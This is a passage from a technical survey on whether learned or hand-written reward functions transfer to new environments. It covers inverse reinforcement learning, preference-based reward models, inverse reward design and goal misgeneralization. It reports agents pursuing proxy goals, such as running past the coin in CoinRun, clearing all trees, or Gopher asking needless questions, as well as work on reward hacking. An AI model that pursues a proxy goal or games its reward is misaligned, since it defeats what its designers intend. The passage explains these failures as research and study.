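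One of their examples has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 for every step in state 1 and 0 for every step in state 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and each run is equally likely to start in either state.

| Setting | Chance that the next state is 0 |
|---|---|
| Expert A | 75%, whatever the expert does |
| Expert B | 25%, plus a small β if the expert takes action 0 in state 0 |
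| New setting | 100% after action 0 in state 0, otherwise 0% |

Suppose the program recovers the exact negative of the true reward, −1 for every step in state 1. Expert A's actions have no effect, so A chooses between them at random. An agent that hated state 1 would do the same, so the wrong reward fits A's behaviour perfectly. Expert B's actions have only a slight effect. With β = 0.01, B takes action 1 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, while the wrong reward predicts 49.8%. It would take about 50,000 observations of this choice for the difference to reach twice the standard error.

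In the new setting, action 1 takes the agent from state 0 to state 1, where it stays for good. An agent with the true reward makes that move about 79% of the time at each step. An agent with the recovered reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time. If it starts there, it collects a value of about 5.9 when 15.5 was possible. It loses nothing if it starts in state 1, so the average loss is 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (Their printed formula for the new transition law seems to contain a misprint. Taken literally, it gives a loss of about 1.1, whereas a law that makes state 1 permanent gives 4.81.)

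The sign flip is a case of averaged shaping. Under Expert A's transition law, potentials of 4.5 for state 0 and 6.5 for state 1 give an average shaping term of 0 in state 0 and −2 in state 1, so a reward of 1 in state 1 becomes −1. Under the new law, shaping with the same potentials would add 1.35 to the original reward for moving from state 0 to state 1 and subtract only 0.65 for each step in state 1. The recovered reward instead adds nothing for the move and subtracts 2 for each step in state 1.

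### The rank condition and principal angles

Earlier researchers had found a test for whether two experts are enough, and this example passes it. Write each possible averaged shaping term as a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Under a given transition law, these lists form a subspace with one dimension per state. An error can escape both experts only if it belongs to both of their subspaces. Adding the same constant to every reward always does, but this is harmless when the task never ends. Two experts therefore suffice if the subspaces share nothing else. To check this, one places the matrices that generate them side by side and requires

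rank[ E − γP⁰, E − γP¹ ] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, P⁰ and P¹ contain the two transition laws, and E is a matrix of zeros and ones that matches each state-action pair to its state. The rank is the number of independent columns. With two states, the rank must be 3, which is true for any β above zero.

The test gives a yes-or-no answer, and even a tiny difference between the subspaces counts as a yes. That is enough for someone who knows the experts' policies exactly. Real demonstrations give only an estimate of those policies, and if the subspaces are nearly parallel, a small error in the estimate can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

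Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the test with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The smallest principal angle between two transition laws is always zero because of the shared constants, so the next one, θ₂, is the angle of interest. If each expert's behaviour falls at most ε₀ short of the best possible under the recovered reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every transition law, with

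ε = ε₀ / [ ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ]

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. In geometrical terms, each expert confines the recovered reward to a band around the true one. The two bands cross in a diamond, which gets longer as they come closer to parallel. If the other terms stay the same, the bound at an angle of 2° is about 800 times the bound at 60°.

The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of experts than for predicting a loss. Under the standard assumptions about the expert's randomness, with rewards of at most 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound includes a factor of about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that their constants tend to be large and describe only the worst case. In a test on a simulated grid, one expert worked in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the recovered reward then transferred better to a south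 wind and to still air with rearranged controls.

They also prove that, with a single expert and rewards from a bounded set, the loss in a new setting is small when the expert's fit is good and the largest principal angle between the two transition laws is small. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a reward may fail under a very similar law, because under these assumptions one expert is enough to limit the loss but not to guarantee that there is none.

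### Making inferred rewards more transferable

One remedy is to allow only rewards that depend on the state. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Amin, Jiang and Singh showed that this can identify the reward up to a constant. It works when the expert's actions influence what happens next strongly enough, because an averaged shaping term then usually differs between actions and the restriction excludes it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example shows why that condition is needed, since the true reward and its negative both depend only on the state and the restriction excludes neither. The robot's penalty for slipping could also remain unidentified. Once the robot is on the short route it has no more choices, so a program can offset a change in the penalty for being on the route with a change in the penalty for being on the floor. The restriction also rules out aims that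 concern actions, such as saving energy on a manoeuvre, unless the designer includes the last action in the state.

Watching experts under different transition laws needs no such restriction. If the robot's expert always takes the route with the lower expected cost, its choice on each floor puts a limit of 4/p on c, the cost of a slip. Taking the short route at p = 0.05 shows that c is below 80, and taking the long route at p = 0.4 shows that c is above 10. A trial on the damp floor, at p = 0.15, would then be much more informative than another at 0.05, because taking the short route there would lower the upper limit to about 27.

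Demonstrations take up an expert's time, so it makes sense to choose their settings carefully. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) gives the example of a maze with three goal squares. The expert always walks to the nearest one, so more demonstrations in the same maze will not reveal the other two. The paper's method keeps a range of plausible rewards and searches for the maze in which a policy based on that range would do worst. The expert then demonstrates in that maze.

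*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical guarantee. Its program first collects demonstrations in each available setting in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. For each setting, it then calculates how much each possible error in the estimate would change the best policy there. It asks the expert to work in the setting where the best policy is most sensitive to the errors that past demonstrations have done least to rule out.

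After the warm-up, the worst loss across the available settings falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of settings. In other settings, part of the loss may never go away, because it depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available settings can reveal. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the randomness of the expert's choices is also known. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to imperfect experts, but with an additional error.

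The tests used small random decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each program received 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 transition laws and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of laws. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
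|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's policy, one law | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferring a reward, one law | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Inferring a reward, each law in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When the demonstrations came from only one transition law, the inferred reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the expert's policy. This is evidence against the idea that a reward function transfers better than a policy, at least when the reward is inferred from one setting. With several laws, inference did far better than copying in the sets where the laws differed evenly. In the mixed sets, inference was barely better than copying when it took each law in turn, and most of the improvement came from choosing the laws actively. Active choice did not help when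 all the available laws revealed the same information.

Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations needed most on a set of 100 mazes. Choosing actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to perform as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The guarantee does not cover that version because it skips the warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

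The program often requested demonstrations in mazes with no reachable goal. The simulated expert wandered evenly around them, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. A human expert might stop or search for a way through, and the program could then make a wrong inference. The tests used only simulated experts that followed the assumed model of choice exactly.

In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) use neural networks on more complex simulated robots. They train one network to represent the dynamics and another to represent the goal, so that a program can combine dynamics from one source setting with a goal from another. Their method scored higher than the alternatives in four standard simulations. It needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task, and a few expert states from the target setting. The target setting's dynamics and goal must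 also each appear somewhere in the source data.

### Preferences and the optimal advantage function

People who can't demonstrate a task can often still judge attempts at it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they compare pairs of short clips or answers, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(total reward of clip 1 − total reward of clip 2)

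where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If the model is right, comparisons can reveal much more than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between clips of any length would determine the reward for every transition that can occur. For the robot, people would compare a trip that included a slip with one that did not, and the strength of their preference would reveal the cost of 20. The result depends on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formula describes.

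People may not judge clips by their total score, as the usual model assumes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes two clips from a task that deducts 1 point per step. Both clips last two steps, so both score −2. In one, the agent moves along the best path, and in the other, its moves leave it 4 points worse off in the long run. The usual model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but most people would presumably prefer the one with the better moves. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that a model based on the quality of decisions fitted a set of human preferences better than the usual one.

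The measure of quality in their model is the optimal advantage function:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Here V\*(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best action in each state has an advantage A\*(s, a) of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. If people compare clips by their total advantage, a program built on the assumption that they compare total reward will learn an approximation of A\* and treat it as a reward function.

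In the source setting, an exactly learned A\* has the same best policies as the true reward. No action scores above zero, so no path can total more than zero, and an agent that always takes the best action totals exactly zero. Knox and colleagues note that the best policies stay the same for any discount factor used with A\*, since an agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step has nothing to gain by looking ahead.

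The same argument works for any transition law, which makes A\* a poor reward function to reuse. In any target setting with the same states and actions, the policy that was best in the source setting still scores zero, and no other policy can score more. Planning with an exact A\* therefore returns the source policy. In the two-route example, the advantages at the source are 0 for the short route and −3 for the long one. On the wet floor they should be −4 and 0, but the learned function still contains 0 and −3. The planner therefore chooses the short route and loses 4 on every trip, just as the stored policy did. Accurate measurements of the new floor can't help, because the learned function no longer includes a penalty for slipping.

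A\* is also an example of averaged shaping. With V\* as the potential, the average of the true reward and the shaping term is

E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) ] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Ng and colleagues had identified V\* as an especially good potential for speeding up learning, because it puts all the information needed to act well in the immediate reward. Knox and colleagues confirmed that a standard learning program improved faster with a learned approximation of A\* as its reward than with the true reward. Rapid learning in the source setting is therefore not evidence that a reward function will transfer, because the feature that speeds up learning can also be what ties the function to that setting.

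When the program learns A\* imperfectly, problems can appear even in the source setting. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every learned value doesn't change how well the values fit the preferences, so the best action in a state may score slightly above or below zero. If an agent can repeat a loop with a positive total, it gets the highest total by never finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, it does so by finishing, even when it should carry on. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned function as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the difference was in the predicted direction. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

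Reusing an inferred reward function can expose an error in the constant it adds at each step. In a task of fixed length, every policy collects the constant the same number of times, so it doesn't change which policy scores best. If someone then uses the function in a task that the agent can cut short or prolong, the constant gives the agent a reason to quit early if it is negative, or to stall if it is positive.

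### Reward models for language models

Developers used comparisons of this kind to train ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Raters compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to write replies that score well. Knox and colleagues point out that this last step treats each reply as if nothing came after it, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. That is strange for a system that holds long conversations, and the developers gave no reason for it. It makes sense if raters judge decisions, because the reward model then approximates the optimal advantage function, and picking the highest-scoring reply is the right way to use it. The code is the same under either interpretation of the raters' choices.

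The interpretation starts to matter when someone takes the reward model beyond that use. The reasons Knox and colleagues mention for doing so are to let a model learn from the long-term results of its replies and to cope better with changes in the transition law, which in a conversation includes how the user responds. Raters may favour a reply that asks a clarifying question because they expect an answer within seconds. A reward model trained on their choices could score the question just as highly in a job that runs overnight with nobody there to answer. Raising the discount factor would not correct this if the scores are advantages.

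Knox and colleagues recommend that developers who need a true reward function search for a reward whose advantages explain the preferences, instead of treating the advantages as rewards. This method is hard to use for language models because the program must re-estimate the optimal advantage function at every training step as the candidate reward changes.

The case for reading reward models as advantage functions is still mostly theoretical. Knox and colleagues ran their experiments only in grid worlds, using preferences generated from their own model, and they accept that the model does not describe everyone. Real raters probably respond to both decisions and outcomes, in which case a reward model would contain some of the true penalties and some of the source setting's probabilities. Knox and colleagues suggest looking for ways to influence how people give their preferences. For a reward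 meant for reuse, that could mean asking raters to compare outcomes directly, such as a delivery with a slip and one without, whose rewards differ by 20 on any floor.

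## Reward functions written for one environment

Even a reward function written by hand, rather than inferred from behaviour, can depend on the source setting. Designers usually adjust a proxy reward, their stand-in for what they want, until the system behaves well in the environments they test. The reward may then leave out anything those environments lack. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot must travel to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and lawns, so she rewards quick arrival and penalises grass. The robot later reaches lava, which her reward function does not penalise, and drives into it.

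Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, given the environment she had in mind. They call this inverse reward design and compare it to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Alice's penalty for grass is informative in the same way because a different penalty could have changed what the robot did in her tests, but no value for lava could have changed what she saw in them.

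### The observation model and the posterior

As in Abbeel and Ng's work, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, here such things as steps and grass squares, and the value of a behaviour is w · μ. The method also assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the source environment, as judged by her true reward:

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp( β w · μ(v) )

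The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The other symbols are:

- M, the source environment without its reward function
- v, the weights that the designer wrote
- w, a candidate for the true weights
- μ(v), the average total of each feature when the robot plans with v in M
- β, the designer's assumed reliability, where 0 means that she writes any reward function with equal probability and a high value means that she nearly always writes one of the best

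Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate, given what the designer wrote:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp( β w · μ(v) ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp( β w · μ(v′) ) over every set of weights v′ that the designer could have written. Without the division by Z(w), a candidate w that gave every kind of behaviour a high score would seem to explain any reward function well.

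Suppose the source environment has two routes to the target. One has 10 steps on dirt, the other has 6 steps with 4 of them on grass, and every step loses 1 point. With Alice's reward function, the robot takes the dirt route. Two candidates for the true reward start out equally probable. One has no penalty for grass, and the other subtracts an extra 3 points per grass square. The dirt route scores −10 under both, while the grass route scores −6 under the first and −18 under the second. If Alice was choosing between two reward functions, one leading to each route, and β is 0.5, her choice had a probability of about 12% under the first candidate and 98% under the second. The posterior probability of the grass penalty is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%.

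### The weight on lava

No route in M touches lava, so the lava feature is zero whatever Alice writes. For every v′,

w · μ(v′) = (the sum over all the other features) + w_lava × 0

The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. The number Alice's own reward function assigns to lava makes no difference, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour in her tests.

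Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −5, 0 and +5. After the robot reads Alice's reward function, it is much more confident that grass is bad, but each lava weight still has a probability of one third. The inference prevents the robot from mistaking an untested zero for a decision that lava is harmless, but it cannot reveal that lava is dangerous.

### Planning for bad cases

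The robot now has to cross a new map. The direct route takes 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and the detour takes 10 steps on dirt.

| Lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +5 | 4 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | −10 |

A robot that follows the written reward, with a lava weight of 0, takes the direct route. A robot that maximises the average reward over the candidates also takes it, because this is the same as planning with the average weights and ignores how uncertain they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

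The protection this gives depends on the prior. The robot takes the detour only if the candidates include a lava weight below −2. If the lowest weight were −1, the direct route would score −8 at worst and the robot would drive through the lava.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the candidate with a lava weight of +5 subtracts an extra 30 points from every route. The direct route still scores higher than the detour under this candidate, at −26 compared with −40, but these are now the worst-case scores for both routes, so the robot crosses the lava. One solution is to measure each candidate's rewards relative to its reward for typical behaviour in the source environment. If the typical route there is 10 steps on dirt, the detour scores 0 under every candidate and the direct route scores −6 at worst, so the robot takes the detour again. This reference point performed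 best of the three that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, but they suspect that the right choice depends on the situation.

They also found it much safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route. A program can examine only a limited sample of candidates, and the whole-route version works well only if a single sampled candidate contains a bad enough weight for every type of terrain.

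### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a set of simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured failure as the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest condition, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. Robots that planned directly with the proxy reward often had no reason to avoid lava, while those that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning avoided it reliably.

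In another condition, the robot had two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. Suppose that reaching a target should earn 10 points. Only the sum of the two sensors' target weights affects behaviour in training, so the written reward is useful evidence about the sum but not about how it is split. Weights of 10 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 10 or 5 and 5. A real target earns 10 points under all of these candidates, while a lava square earns anything from 0 to 10 if grass counts as 0. The worst-case planner therefore prefers the real target. The robot went to the lava squares less often than one that took the written reward literally.

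These conditions are artificial, because a designer who had built a lava detector would probably have remembered to penalise lava. In two harder tests, the robot had no lava feature. Instead, it read 50 numbers from each square, drawn from a different distribution for each type of terrain. Alice wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had two ways of turning these values into a reward function.

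In the first, she fitted a linear formula to 1,000 sample readings from the three familiar types of terrain. Many formulas fit those samples about equally well but give very different values for lava readings. Some penalise lava, so the cautious robot avoided it, and the results were close to those in the simplest condition.

In the second, she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to the labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of the three labels, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as a target. The reward inference then worked from misclassified terrain. Uncertainty about the reward helps much less if an earlier part of the system discards the difference between lava and a target.

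### What the method needs

The program must know which environment the designer had in mind. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Hadfield-Menell described a company that develops household robots in a warehouse fitted out like a range of homes. Its engineers adjust the reward until the robots behave well there. A record of what was in the warehouse shows which concerns the engineers could have tested. An inaccurate record could do harm, because if it listed lava that was never in a test, the program would interpret the lack of a penalty for lava as deliberate.

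The features and the prior must also allow for the missing concern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match the true reward. Caution then fails because none of the candidate rewards is right. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP about simulations in which a robot learned from a person's orders. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, since the robot eventually ruled them out. When features the person cared about were missing, the robot could become confidently wrong, and it sometimes disobeyed the first order. More data may not fix this, since Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that such a robot continues to take suboptimal actions with some probability indefinitely.

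Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice could have written. One shortcut uses only a sample of these reward functions. Another has the robot plan in the source environment with the written reward, treat the result as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and apply inverse reinforcement learning. The second shortcut is much easier than the exact computation, but it shows that a written reward may contain no more information than demonstrations from one setting, with all their ambiguity.

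A more recent method avoids the inference. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with a reference policy and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions that this policy visits. They derive a formula for the worst true reward that fits this assumption, and train a new policy to do well under it. The policy's improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

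r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

where G is its improvement on the proxy, also in standard deviations, and D measures how far its visits to states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. With G = 1 and D = 2, the guarantee is a gain of 0.2 if r = 0.8. If r = 0.6, the policy could be 0.2 worse than the reference.

In five test environments, Liu and colleagues got better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalised departures from the reference policy but optimised a single fixed proxy. Their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits. Outside these, the worst-case reward has no lower limit, so lava remains a problem if the reference policy never encounters it.

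Caution can also lose the robot points. In the example, the detour wastes 4 points if lava is harmless, and the robot gives up 14 if the unfamiliar squares contain gold worth 5 points each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that improving on this will depend mainly on asking the designer further questions.

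### More evidence from designers

One way to narrow the range of plausible rewards is to ask for several reward functions. With Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes a separate one for each training environment and never has to find one that works in all of them. A program multiplies the evidence from each:

P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N)

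An environment with dirt and grass can reveal how the designer trades off those two terrains, and one with grass and gravel can do the same for that pair. Thirty people tried the method on grid maps, and 60 tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, they took 51.4% less time than when they wrote one reward function for all the environments, and the results had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

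In follow-up tests on grid maps, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With two types the trade-offs were trivial, and with all five each environment was as complicated as the whole problem. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so the studies did not test whether people can decide for themselves what they want. The robot also planned with the average of the candidate rewards. If lava is missing from every training environment, averaging offers no more protection than it did in the example above.

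The program can also ask the designer about preferences that the final reward function doesn't reveal. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who adjusts a shopping assistant until it picks a $7 non-stop flight. She also dislikes overnight flights, but never adds a penalty for them because none of the assistant's mistakes draw her attention to them. The program then asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but by choosing the second she shows that avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2.

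Mindermann and colleagues chose each question by how much information they expected the answer to provide. In simulations, the inferred rewards led to lower regret in new environments than the original method did. Even randomly chosen small questions did better than the original method after as few as five answers. The simulated designers made errors exactly as the program assumed, so real designers may be harder to learn from. The questions also can't reveal the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment. A program can ask Alice about overnight flights because some are on offer, but it can't ask about lava without a map that includes lava.

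Different sources of evidence about a reward function may conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a person who asks for avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. At least one model of how her preferences affect her behaviour must be wrong. Multiplying the evidence, as Ratner and colleagues do, then gives every candidate reward function a very low probability, and rescaling can favour one for no good reason.

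Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead simulate behaviour under both rewards, mix it in varying proportions and infer a reward from each mixture. In the environment used for the simulation, following any inferred reward is guaranteed to do at least as well as following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee does not carry over to a new environment, where the inferred rewards need to include the true reward itself.

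A second version therefore also mixes the rewards one feature at a time. In a simulated kitchen, one reward gave 3 points for cake and the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Under the first version, the robot turned its flour into dough, which it could use for either cake or toast. The second version also covered the case where both 3s were mistakes and the person wanted pasta, so the robot kept the flour. A wider range of candidates is more likely to include the true reward, but it gives the robot less guidance about what to do.

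### Generalising from intent

These methods use more evidence or more caution, but they have no general knowledge about unfamiliar objects. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, get this knowledge from a language model. Their method keeps a learned reward function fixed and translates each new situation into familiar terms:

1. The language model compares demonstrations that a person prefers with ordinary robot movements in the same scenes, and writes down the probable intent, such as packing art supplies.
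2. It matches each new object to a training object that serves the same purpose, or labels it a distractor if it is irrelevant.
3. The old reward function scores the translated situation.

If the training object was a paintbrush, a method based on appearance may match it to a scrubber, and one based on words may match it to a toothbrush. GIFT matches it to modelling clay if the intent is to pack art supplies, but would leave the clay out if the intent is to set aside painting supplies.

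Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects that were not in the training scenes: carrying a mug, sweeping around a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. They measured how often the reward function favoured whichever of two robot movements a person with the intended aim would prefer. GIFT improved on the next-best method by 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two. One of the other methods used the same language model without the inferred intent, so the model's general knowledge alone does not explain the gains. In tests with a physical robot arm, GIFT also gave high scores to packing clay as an art supply and storing a phone as a valuable.

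The paper includes a bound on translation error. If similar situations have similar rewards, the error along a path is at most a constant times the total dissimilarity between the new situations and their matches. But the bound measures similarity according to the inferred intent, so it doesn't limit the error that results if the language model misinterprets what the person wants. In the tests, the language model was given written descriptions of the objects, which a robot would normally have to produce from camera images.

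A language model would probably identify lava as dangerous, but GIFT can only act on this by matching lava to something the old reward function penalises. In the earlier example, if it matched lava to grass at −3 per square, the direct route would score −12 and the robot would take the detour. If it labelled lava a distractor with no penalty, the direct route would score −6 and the robot would drive through. GIFT repeats each match ten times and keeps the most common answer, which removes occasional errors but not consistent ones. It cannot withhold an uncertain match, and Amin and colleagues suggest that a later version could measure its uncertainty and ask the user.

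## Goals that coincide in training and diverge afterwards

Alice's robot drove into lava because her reward function left lava out. A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. This can happen when an unintended goal, or proxy goal, requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in the source setting and so earns nearly the same reward. If the two goals require different behaviour in the target setting, the policy may skilfully pursue the proxy goal there. Shah and colleagues point out that when two policies score equally well in training, which one emerges depends on the learning program's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from.

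### CoinRun and other early demonstrations

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in the Procgen suite. The player must get past obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in the ordinary game is always at the right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this version and then tested them with the coin somewhere else. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they ran to the right end and often went straight past the coin.

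The layout of the obstacles varied across training levels, but the coin's position never did, so the variation did not separate the two aims. Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels prevented the failure.

Shah and colleagues' companion-following agent came from an earlier project on learning by imitation and was not designed to fail. In that project, the correct order of the spheres changed from one episode to the next. By copying the expert bot, the agent usually got the order right on its first try instead of finding it by trial and error. When the bot took a wrong order, an agent with the intended aim would have followed it only until the first penalty and then started to explore.

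Shah and colleagues also built an example in which an agent learned a proxy goal because its training episodes were short. In a small grid world, the agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing, but each could destroy one monster. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then switch to apples. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps. The failure was only partial, because the agent did shift somewhat towards apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

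An agent can also enter a new setting by becoming more skilled. In another grid world from Shah and colleagues, the agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back after the last one was gone, the agent eliminated them permanently.

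The same kind of failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question, which had been correct in every example.

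### Distinguishing levels and a near-optimal wrong policy

The 2% result from CoinRun raises the question of how rare the revealing cases can be before training fails to correct a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal answer. Its main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The true goal is to reach the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. The paper sorts levels into two kinds:

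- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible value for the true goal.

The second definition uses the phrase "some policy" because a mouse heading for the corner may pass the cheese by luck. Both definitions cover only policies that pursue the proxy goal, because training can correct such a policy only in situations where it loses reward.

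Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in the source setting and β their share in the target setting, with the other levels non-distinguishing. The danger arises when α is small and β is large. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average value is within ε of the best. With values scaled between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, at least one acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy goal in the target setting and loses more than β × C of the true value there.

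For example, suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and a mouse heading for the corner never happens to pass the cheese.

| Policy | Source average (α = 1%) | Target average (β = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 |

If ε is 0.02, the corner policy counts as good enough in training, although it loses 0.9 in the target. Its average score of 0.99 would probably look like a success.

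The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy, not how likely this is. A related experiment suggests that a learning program may learn the proxy goal first. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, taking the cheese on the way if it could, and only later learned to go directly to the cheese. Regret fell in steps, while an estimate of the policy's complexity rose. The corner seems to have been a simpler goal to learn, so a program that stops training early could keep it even when levels that distinguish the two goals are common.

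### Training against the highest regret

Maximising the average score gives a rare level little weight. The alternative is to choose the policy whose highest regret in any level is as low as possible:

minimise over π: max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

Here θ stands for a level. In practice, another program, called the adversary, searches for levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy then trains on them. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary can move the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow it.

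Theorem 2 states that this objective rules out the wrong policy in the example. The argument has three steps:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret everywhere. The lowest possible value of the highest regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. Its average regret in any target made up of those levels is then also at most ε, whatever β is.

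The corner policy has a regret of 1 in a level where the cheese is not in the corner, so it fails the test if ε is 0.02. The guarantee weakens in proportion if the adversary falls slightly short of finding the worst levels. It also needs an adjustment if the policy can see only part of the level, because some regret may then be unavoidable.

Regret is a better objective for the adversary than a low score. An adversary that minimised the mouse's score could wall off the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from a maze that no policy can solve. Regret is zero in such a maze, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Regret compares each score with the best possible score in that level, which serves as a reference point. Inverse reward design needed a reference point for a similar reason.

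### The maze experiments

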